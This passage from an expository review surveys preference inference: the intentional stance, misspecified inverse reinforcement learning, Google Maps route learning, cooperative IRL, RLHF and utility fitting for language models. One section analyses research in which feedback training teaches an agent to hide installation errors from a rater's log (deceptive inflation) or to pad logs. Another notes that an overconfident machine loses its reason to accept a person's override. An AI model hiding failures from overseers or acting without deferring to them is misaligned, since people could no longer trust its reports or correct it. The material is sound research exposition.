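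The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted the premise and judged attributions of beliefs and desires by their usefulness. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume the thing works as its maker or evolution designed it to, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance is the best way to predict a chess computer's next move, even for someone who could in principle trace every electron.

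Dennett's counterpart to the stone was a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The description fits, but we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, so the beliefs and desires don't help us predict anything. For Dennett, something has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and well. In his view, this doesn't make beliefs and desires arbitrary, because someone who predicted human affairs from physics alone would miss a real pattern.

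This answers the objection when the aim is to predict the agent, but not when the aim is to find out which preferences to satisfy. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts Dennett's stance with a "preference stance", which is meant for finding out which preferences to satisfy. Several accounts of what an agent wants may predict its behaviour equally well, and an observer who means to act on one of them still has to choose between them.

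In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg showed how to calculate which stance better fits a system. They describe the system either as a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which tries to optimize some function. The observer gives each kind of description a prior probability, spreads it over the possible rules or goals, and uses Bayes' rule to find which kind explains the behaviour better. They demonstrated the method on the paths of an object on a small grid.

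In a made-up example, an object makes eight left or right turns, two at each of four colours of wall. The observer considers 16 devices, one for every way of assigning a turn to each colour, and 16 agents, each heading for a different destination. At each turn, every device or agent goes the way its rule or goal requires with probability 0.9.

- Suppose the object always turns the same way at walls of the same colour, and each destination explains only four of the turns. One device explains all eight. The average probability of the path is about 0.028 under the devices and 0.00007 under the agents, so the odds are about 430 to 1 that the object is a device.
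- Suppose instead that it turns left at one wall of each colour and right at the other, and one destination explains every turn while the rest explain four each. The odds are then about 410 to 1 that it is an agent.

Averaging over possible goals makes it harder to mistake a stone for an agent just because some goal fits its path. A long enough list of goals would include one that fits any path, but each goal on a long list starts with a small share of the probability, so a goal invented to match the path adds little to the average. A goal can make up for its small starting share by explaining many turns at once.

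The result depends on which devices and agents the observer lists. If the observer added devices that could remember where they had been, one of them might explain the second path as well as any destination does. The method also fixes the planner in advance by assuming that every listed agent pursues its goal fairly competently. An agent that wanted to avoid a destination but always chose the worst way to do so would leave the same path as one heading for it, so the calculation can show that goals describe the object well without showing that the assumed planner is correct.

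### The cost of a slightly wrong planner

Even an observer who accepts some normative assumptions will have only an approximately right model of the agent's planner, its way of deciding. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the usual behaviour models are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

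| Assumed behaviour | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with the ordinary Q | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong noise level |
| Softmax with the soft Q | Some, but the condition has no simple description | Only a wrong noise level |
| Always optimal | None | None |

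The top row is fairly reassuring. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 73% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes the softmax rule will wrongly conclude that the stakes are the same in every state, but will still know which action the agent prefers in each. The mistake matters if the agent later has to trade a loss in one state for a gain in another.

If the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition model, none of the three models can guarantee even the right optimal policies, except in environments where actions make no difference. For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 two steps later. The later reward is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to it now, so the agent usually takes the 1. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.9 correctly infers the value of 0.75 from how often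 the agent does this, but concludes that the later reward's size is 0.75/0.81, or about 0.93. If both rewards were available immediately, this observer would give the agent the 1 instead of the 3. Skalse and Abate found the result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

These conditions are either met or not, so they don't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between two rewards, after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if one reward is the negative of the other. The paper concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

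This can happen when the agent is nearly indifferent. If the two-state agent heads for B 50.1% of the time, a softmax observer infers that it likes B, but if the figure is 49.9%, the observer infers the opposite. The policies are almost the same, yet the distance between the inferred rewards is 1. Because little is at stake for this agent, the distance overstates how bad the error is, unless a helper goes to great lengths to satisfy the inferred preference.

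Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they start with a bad case. For any record of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the observer's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They do this by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact angles in the record. A spike at 12.31 degrees hardly changes the overall distribution, but it can completely change which reward makes the record most likely. Real people are unlikely to have such spikes, let alone at the angles that the observer happened to record.

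To exclude such cases, Hong and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × D

where c measures how strongly concave the function is, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true policy and the assumed one, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the observer halves D by improving the model, the bound halves too.

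They also bound D for particular mistakes. If the agent's transition model is wrong by Δ (the largest total difference in probabilities for any action), D is at most 2kMΔ/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions, M the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 1,000 × Δ. Such a bound shows that the error shrinks along with the mistake, but it is too loose for an observer to estimate the error in practice.

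Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of an agent affect the inferred reward. In three small mazes, simulated agents either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. In each case, small departures from the assumed model caused small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed good play would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers mixed more real human behaviour into the assumed model, the estimate of the landing target improved steadily.

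The two sets of results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how much the observer already knows. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they measure errors by the distance between parameters. By that measure, a reward and its double can be far apart even though they rank every policy identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, only one number was also unknown, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The observer already knew that the players wanted to land on the pad, so the possibilities never included an anti-rational player who was trying to miss it.

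## Learning human values from behaviour and feedback

A programmer can write a reward function for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, an example Rawat and Rust take from a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Developers therefore often fit a reward function to what people do, or to which of two results people say is better, and then train an AI system to maximize it. Like the researchers who studied the landing game, these developers assume that people mostly try to get what they want. The remaining difficulties mostly concern what people believe and whether one reward function can describe what they value.

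### Routes in Google Maps

As far as Rawat and Rust know, the Google Maps model mentioned earlier is still the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) treats the world's road network as a Markov decision process with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. Every stretch has a negative reward, and the traveller tries to reach the destination with the highest total reward. The rewards don't depend on the destination, so the app can calculate them once and then search for the best route whenever someone asks for directions.

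The simplest version used about 3,900 parameters to weigh features such as travel time, distance and road surface. The final version, with 360 million, combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every stretch of road. After fitting it to the 110 million trips, Barnes and colleagues checked on other trips how often the recommended route was exactly the one the person had taken:

| Method | Cars, worldwide | Two-wheelers, nine urban areas |
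|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Fitted reward | 49.6% | 55.6% |

The reported improvements of 16% and 24% are relative to the hand-tuned version and measure how well the model predicts the routes people took, which isn't quite the same as giving them better routes. All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and a driver who follows the app's directions reveals little about their own preferences.

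A fitted reward can predict people's choices well without describing what they want. For example, the observer's map wrongly listed a stretch of road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the fitted reward included a large positive adjustment for the gated stretch. This adjustment compensates for the map error and doesn't reflect a preference for driving through the gate. If someone corrected the map without refitting the reward, the app would send too many people down that road.

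The fit also required a model of how drivers plan. Barnes and colleagues assumed that drivers choose the first H turns by the softmax rule and then take the best route from there. With H = 1 this is Ramachandran and Amir's method, and with no limit on H it is the maximum entropy method. H = 10 gave the best accuracy, perhaps because people compare many routes nearby and only approximate the rest of the trip. But the method beat the next-best version of inverse reinforcement learning by only 0.4% for cars, so the result is weak evidence about how drivers think.

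### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A machine that acts on someone's behalf shouldn't simply adopt their reward function as its own. A robot that watches its owner drink coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the owner, not to want coffee itself. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues therefore described the problem as a game between a person and a machine, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

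This changes how the person should act. A person who is alone might tidy only the messiest room, but with a robot watching, they might do a little in every room to show which kinds of mess bother them. An observer who assumed they were acting as if alone would conclude that they prefer to leave rooms half tidied.

It also gives the machine a reason to let the person overrule it. The same group showed this in 2017 with a machine that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person block it. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the person knows which case is true and blocks the action when it is bad, proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if U is the action's unknown value,

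E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so a machine that shares the person's reward never loses by deferring to someone who always judges correctly.

The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes or the machine is nearly certain. If the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, proposing the action is worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, which is still better than acting at once. But if the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8, and proposing the action is worth less than that if the person errs more than 1% of the time. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on the machine being uncertain when it should be. A machine with the wrong model of how people choose could become very sure of the wrong reward function, and would then have no reason to wait for the person's decision.

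### Comparisons as revealed preferences

Developers of language models mostly use a simpler kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two outputs and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward function to these choices and trains the system to score highly on it. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which a rater prefers A to B with probability

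P(A over B) = exp(βG(A)) / [exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where G is the return, the total reward for a whole sequence of actions or a whole answer. This is the softmax rule for a menu of two. The developer finds G by maximum likelihood, so training on comparisons is a revealed preference fit in which the rater is the agent. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward function but makes the same assumption about raters.

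Comparisons can reveal more than a policy. With unlimited data and a known β, they determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, because each choice probability gives the difference between two returns. Potential shaping, which made rewards ambiguous when the observer saw only actions, typically changes all returns by the same constant, so it can't change which policy is best. But raters judge options they haven't experienced, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find such comparisons hard to make in the abstract, which would bias the results.

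The formula has no term for the rater's beliefs. It uses G(A), the value of what really happened, and so assumes the rater knows what happened.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In 2017, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case in which raters see only part of what an AI system does.

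Let s be the full sequence of states, o the part the rater sees, and B(s|o) the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o. The rater values what they see at

Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s)

where the sum runs over the possible sequences, and compares outputs by the softmax rule with Ĝ in place of G. If the developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, the result is Ĝ. The developer then trains the system to do whatever looks best to the rater.

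In one of their examples, an agent installs software and leaves a log for the rater to read. It has installed some graphics drivers, worth 1 to the rater, and can now try to install a second package. Success would add 10 and failure would subtract 5. Suppose the two are equally likely. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure would subtract a further 1. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater thinks the agent is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have stopped after the drivers.

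| What the agent does | True expected value | Expected value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second package and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The rater values a silent log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, and a log with a visible failure at −4. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and suspects that some silent logs conceal them. To prevent this, the rater would have to believe that a silent log has at least a 5/6 chance of concealing a failure.

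The rater's suspicion is mistaken only because the rater doesn't update it as the agent's behaviour changes. Once the agent always hides its errors, every silent log means a failure, and a rater who knew this would value silent logs at −5, below visible failures. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would judge its average performance correctly, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

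Too much suspicion from the rater also causes problems. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the rater doubts that an empty log means success. The agent then learns to produce a long log that proves the installation succeeded, although the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They prove a result for cases where the state fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose a policy is best under the fitted reward but not under the true reward. Compared with a truly best policy that the fitted reward ranks lower, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

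A developer who knows B can do better by using the rater's actual likelihood in the fit. A rival return G + D then produces the same comparisons only if D averages to the same constant under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. D must also be a sum of rewards for individual states. If only constants meet both conditions, the comparisons identify the true return up to a constant. This holds in the long-log example but not in the hidden-errors example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, adding 20 to success with suppression and subtracting 20 from success without it gives a rival return that leaves the rater's choices unchanged. Under that return, hiding errors is worth 13 and logging them is worth −6.5.

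Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated rater in four settings where the ordinary fit led to the wrong action. Including the rater's beliefs led to the right action in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the comparisons didn't fully determine the return. They also prove that when the comparisons do fully determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. These results are encouraging, but the simulated rater followed the assumed model exactly, and the developer knew its beliefs. With real raters, the developer would have to find out what they believe.

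### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. Nobody reading a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every sequence of events that might have produced it. Each output has a true amount of each feature and an amount the rater believes it has. The rater's score is the sum of the believed amounts, each weighted by how much the rater likes that feature. The output's true value is the same weighted sum of the true amounts.

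For example, suppose a rater gives a valid program 4 points and subtracts 8 for a security flaw. The rater misses the flaw in one program and gives it 4. If every other program the rater sees is free of flaws, the scores contain no information about how the rater feels about flaws, and a model fitted to them could assign flaws a positive value. Suppose the rater then notices the flaw in a second program and gives it −4. A developer who knows which flaw the rater noticed can infer that a flaw lowers the score by 8, and so that the first program is also worth −4 to the rater. An ordinary fit, which treats both flaws as noticed, would average the two scores and estimate the penalty for a flaw at 4.

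Lang and Forré prove that the developer can recover the true value of any output whose true features are a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed the rated outputs had. The rater can therefore misjudge some outputs, as long as the developer knows how the rater misjudged them.

Developers don't have a list of the features their raters care about. Lang and Forré show that they can use a different list if a linear formula converts it into the rater's true and believed features, and if the comparisons leave no ambiguity under the new list. They propose taking this list from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have found that linear maps can turn these into features that people understand. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. Capturing the rater's beliefs is probably the hardest part, since the AI model would have to represent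 what the rater failed to notice as well as what the output contains.

The machine may also have an incomplete view, as in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), where the learner receives only noisy observations of the true state. Two histories can end in the same observation but justify different beliefs about the state, so a reward fitted to the latest observation alone would not distinguish them. The paper instead fits the reward to the learner's beliefs, which helps only if those beliefs are accurate enough. This does not correct the beliefs of the people who make the comparisons.

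### What raters expect the machine to do next

A rater who sees everything that happened can still be wrong about what the machine will do later. For example, a rater might compare a car that takes a short road along a cliff with one that takes a longer, safer road. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if the rater prefers it and the trained car turns out to be clumsy, the car may drive off the cliff.

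Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore replace the returns in the Bradley–Terry formula with sums of advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, and here the rater calculates it for the policy they imagine the agent will follow. In a simulation, agents crossed a small grid with cliffs, and made a random move some fraction of the time. The table shows the average total reward after training on comparisons from simulated raters who assumed various error rates:

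| Rater assumes | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with the correct assumption produced the best agent in three of the four columns. For the agent that moved randomly 10% of the time, assuming that it made no mistakes worked better. The results also didn't worsen steadily as the assumption got further from the truth, so accurate beliefs seem to help usually, but not always.

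Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's comparisons depend on such beliefs. Participants compared a faster drive with a more cautious one in 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched neither. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

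The study shows that a video can change people's comparisons, but it is less clear that it does so by changing their beliefs. Watching a crash may make people think the car is clumsy or make them care more about safety. Either would make them prefer the cautious drive, so the ambiguity is the same as with Ana's and Ben's umbrellas. Participants who saw the crash described the car's skills less favourably, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. A video of a different car crashing might help to distinguish the two explanations.

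Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers show raters typical samples of the system's current behaviour before asking for comparisons. The samples have to be representative, because a developer could steer raters towards a desired result by leaving out the failures. This might also have helped the rater who was reading silent logs, provided the samples showed what the logs left out.

### Preferences and values

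Even with perfectly informed raters, a developer would learn only their preferences, not their values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Because they collected papers that cite four influential works, mostly about training on human comparisons, they were bound to find many that rely on preferences. Still, the figures suggest that researchers in this area seldom give reasons for using preferences in place of values.

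*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences don't adequately represent human values. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons. A rater may prefer an answer because it is honest, short or flattering. If the preferred answers always have all three qualities, the comparisons can't distinguish these reasons, and the developer won't know which answer the rater would endorse when one is honest and the other is flattering. The paper therefore suggests modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs the standards against one another where possible, and then decides.

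Sometimes a person cannot weigh two options against each other. In their example, someone can stay in a democracy at serious risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say which is better without considering them equally good. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this. If the person picks each option half the time, the model gives both the same value, so an extra £1,000 for moving should make the person choose it more than half the time. If it doesn't, the model has to value the £1,000 at nothing, although the same person would always choose moving with £1,000 over moving without it. No single return function with a fixed β can explain both facts. A developer could at least detect the problem this way, though the same pattern might appear just because choices between very different options are noisier.

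Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms that suit their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. This seems right for a general-purpose assistant, which serves people whose preferences change and conflict. But someone still has to teach the system what the norms require in particular cases, probably with examples and judgments. A rater judging whether an agent was honest can miss a hidden error just as easily as one choosing which log they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people will trade one value against another. Choosing a route is such a task, since most drivers will accept a few extra minutes for an easier road.

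They are also fairly optimistic about inferring preferences from flawed decisions. They propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort, which is called resource rationality. This would explain many biases with one principle and give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. They suggest that it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. Resource rationality does exclude a planner that always defeats itself, but only because the observer has assumed that people aren't like that. The assumption is plausible and psychologists can test many of its predictions, but it is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary.

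In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed his own method for synthesizing a person's preferences into a utility function. His main assumption is that when someone imagines two situations that differ in a few respects and judges one to be better, that judgment counts as a partial preference. The procedure would collect many partial preferences, put them on a common scale, and add them up, weighted by how strongly the person holds them. Preferences about preferences would adjust the weights. For example, if a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't, the wish would reduce the weight of the craving.

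This answers some of the objections to fitting choices directly, because the craving no longer gets extra weight from the smoker usually giving in to it. But the procedure still ends in a single utility function, so it has to put a number on the choice between democracy and security even if the person can't. It also depends on many decisions that the person's judgments don't settle, such as how to scale a mild wish about the distant future against a strong one about today. Two developers who made different but reasonable decisions could derive utility functions that rank the same person's options differently. Armstrong accepts this and aims for a result good enough to avoid disasters, without claiming it is the only correct one.

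## Fitting beliefs and utilities to language models

Training a language model on people's judgments doesn't show its developer which preferences the model has ended up with. Researchers have therefore begun to treat the models as agents and fit utilities and beliefs to their choices. In some ways language models are ideal subjects, because an experimenter can ask one the same question thousands of times, each time in a fresh conversation with no trace of earlier answers, or change one word of the question to see how the answer changes. But the experimenter can't pay a model for honest answers, or assume beforehand that its answers come from anything stable enough to call a preference.

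### Utilities from pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse, and asked which they preferred. They fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This is a random utility model with normally distributed shocks instead of the extreme-value shocks behind the softmax rule. If the difference between two shocks has a standard deviation of 1, an outcome is chosen 84% of the time when its utility is higher by 1, and 98% of the time when it is higher by 2. The choices formed coherent rankings that differed between language models. The developers had not intended some of the preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

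The options in these comparisons are certain outcomes, not gambles, so the sizes of the utility gaps come entirely from how often the answers vary.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven models and four kinds of outcome. Three kinds involved saving lives (of people of a given religion, people from a given country, and animals of a given species), and the fourth was a set of policy proposals. The 28 fits predicted the models' choices on pairs left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Some of these predictions may have been easy, because the life-saving outcomes specify how many lives are saved and most rankings will put more lives above fewer. Average accuracy was lowest for the policy proposals, but still 0.921.

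These figures show that a model's answers to one form of question are consistent with one another. The main objection is that another form of question might produce a different ranking. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the method of asking, the persona in the prompt, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

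### Utilities read from output scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026) made the best measurements of this sensitivity in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where they found a way to observe a model's preferences more directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax rule is an assumption about hidden shocks when applied to people, but it is built into a language model, and the user sets the amount of noise, which engineers call the temperature.

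Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, they could compute the utility gap from a single run as the difference between the scores of "A" and "B". For the five with private weights, they estimated the gap from repeated choices.

The models chose very consistently in some respects. All 12 favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both, and 11 of them ranked sets of three portfolios without a cycle at least 95% of the time. But when the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o chose one of the two letter labels over 99% of the time on average, and even the least biased model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose one 58% of the time.

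The remedy is to ask the model twice, swapping the portfolios the second time, and take half the difference between the two score gaps. Suppose "A" scores 3 higher than "B" in the original order and 1 higher after the swap. Being listed first then adds (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to the gap, and the model prefers the portfolio that was originally first by (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Asking twice recovers this preference, but a user who asks only once will get whichever portfolio is labelled A.

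Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between them, which the softmax derivation rules out. The two Claude models in the study averaged about 0.5 on this test, which corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. Llama 3.1 8B again did best, with 0.92. But its good results may partly reflect indecision, since a model whose scores hardly respond to anything will also hardly respond to irrelevant things. A one-point improvement in a portfolio's utility raised the score gap by 0.039 for Llama, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4, the model that did worst.

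To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the utility of a portfolio with mean return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means aversion to risk. All 12 estimates were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. The difference can matter to someone who lets a model invest for them. Given a choice between a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, the formula gives Qwen utilities of 5.6 and 8.8, so it takes the riskier portfolio. For Ministral they are 4.4 and 0.1, so it takes the safer one.

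### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model's stated preferences would matter more if they also affected its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking their seven models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They described each task as a competition and promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not shown the promise, then judged which piece was better in each of 8,400 such pairs.

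If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the pieces written for preferred outcomes should usually have won. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
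| An added appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The appeal to do well had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger gaps in fitted utility didn't help, and that models wrote no better when 1,000 lives were at stake than when nothing was. Letting the models reason before they wrote an essay made no difference.

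Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence of goals that motivate a model. The data fit this conclusion, but the model's beliefs could also explain them. A model might prefer an outcome but give almost no probability to the sponsor being real, or to a better essay making a win more likely. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against this explanation, because promising them did change the writing. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training could affect the writing even when the cause is obviously imaginary.

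A fitted ranking may be a fair guide to what a model will recommend but a poor guide to how hard it will work. Slama and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

### Preferences and planning in games

Abels and colleagues looked for preferences in strategic games, where a model's mistakes are easy to misread as preferences. Suppose a model shares a stock of fish with a partner. It can take 5 now and leave nothing, or take 3 now and 4 in the next round. A selfish player takes 3 if it plans ahead and 5 if it considers only the current round. An observer who assumed the model planned well would have to attribute taking 5 to some unusual preference.

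Their fit therefore estimates the utility function and the decision rule together, in effect selecting a planner from a short list while finding the reward. The utility function weights the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The decision rule includes a discount factor and a probability of looking only one step ahead, and it allows for noisy choices, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional choices that ignore value.

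Abels and colleagues gave models 24 personas that told them to care more about some things than others, and had them play three games: a public goods game, a common resource game, and a game in which the group must avert a shared disaster. The models also took 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences with the same personas. Preferences fitted to the tests did not consistently predict play in the games. Preferences fitted to one game helped somewhat in predicting play in the others, and allowing for imperfect play gave better predictions than assuming perfect planning. The fitted weights reflected the personas' broad priorities, though less reliably for some models, games and preferences.

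The fit could still be wrong because it assumes a particular policy for the partner. If the model expected a greedier partner than the fit assumes, it would have less reason to leave fish for later, and the observer would overestimate how selfish the model is.

### Fitting the costs of errors

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured models' beliefs by asking for them, which none of the studies discussed so far did. They described a patient to a model and asked for the probability of a particular condition. In a separate conversation with the same facts, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then looked for the utilities that best explained the decisions given the stated probabilities.

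Their loss function has three parameters:

ℓ(a, θ) = c_FP·[a = ill, θ = healthy] + c_FN·[a = healthy, θ = ill] + c_D·[a = defer]

Here a is the decision, θ is the patient's true condition, and each bracket equals 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise. The parameter c_FP is the loss from a false alarm, c_FN the loss from a missed illness, and c_D the loss from deferring. If the model's probability of illness is p, its expected losses are (1 − p)·c_FP for diagnosing illness, p·c_FN for ruling it out, and c_D for deferring. The softmax rule turns these into choice probabilities, making decisions with smaller expected losses more likely. Maximum likelihood then gives estimates of c_FP, c_FN and c_D. Only their ratios are meaningful, because the noise level is unknown.

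Two thresholds determine both ratios. Suppose a model usually rules out illness when p is below 0.125, diagnoses it when p is above 0.5 and defers in between. At 0.5, diagnosing and deferring must be equally bad in expectation, so c_D is half of c_FP. At 0.125, the same holds for ruling out illness and deferring, so 0.125·c_FN = 0.5·c_FP, and a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. Without the stated probabilities, the observer could not tell, as with Ana and Ben, whether the model treats a missed illness as especially bad or assigns illness a high probability.

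The study covered GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 with minimal effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Patient cases in two of the four domains, structural heart disease and diabetes, came from real records. Cases in the other two, fever in children and crying in infants, came from statistical models built by a clinician.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models which costs they would use. Compared with the fitted costs, the models often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and the costs in question. For the last column, the decision prompt included the probability the model had given earlier.

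| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Asking about costs for a specific patient instead of in general didn't help much, with scores between 28% and 60%.

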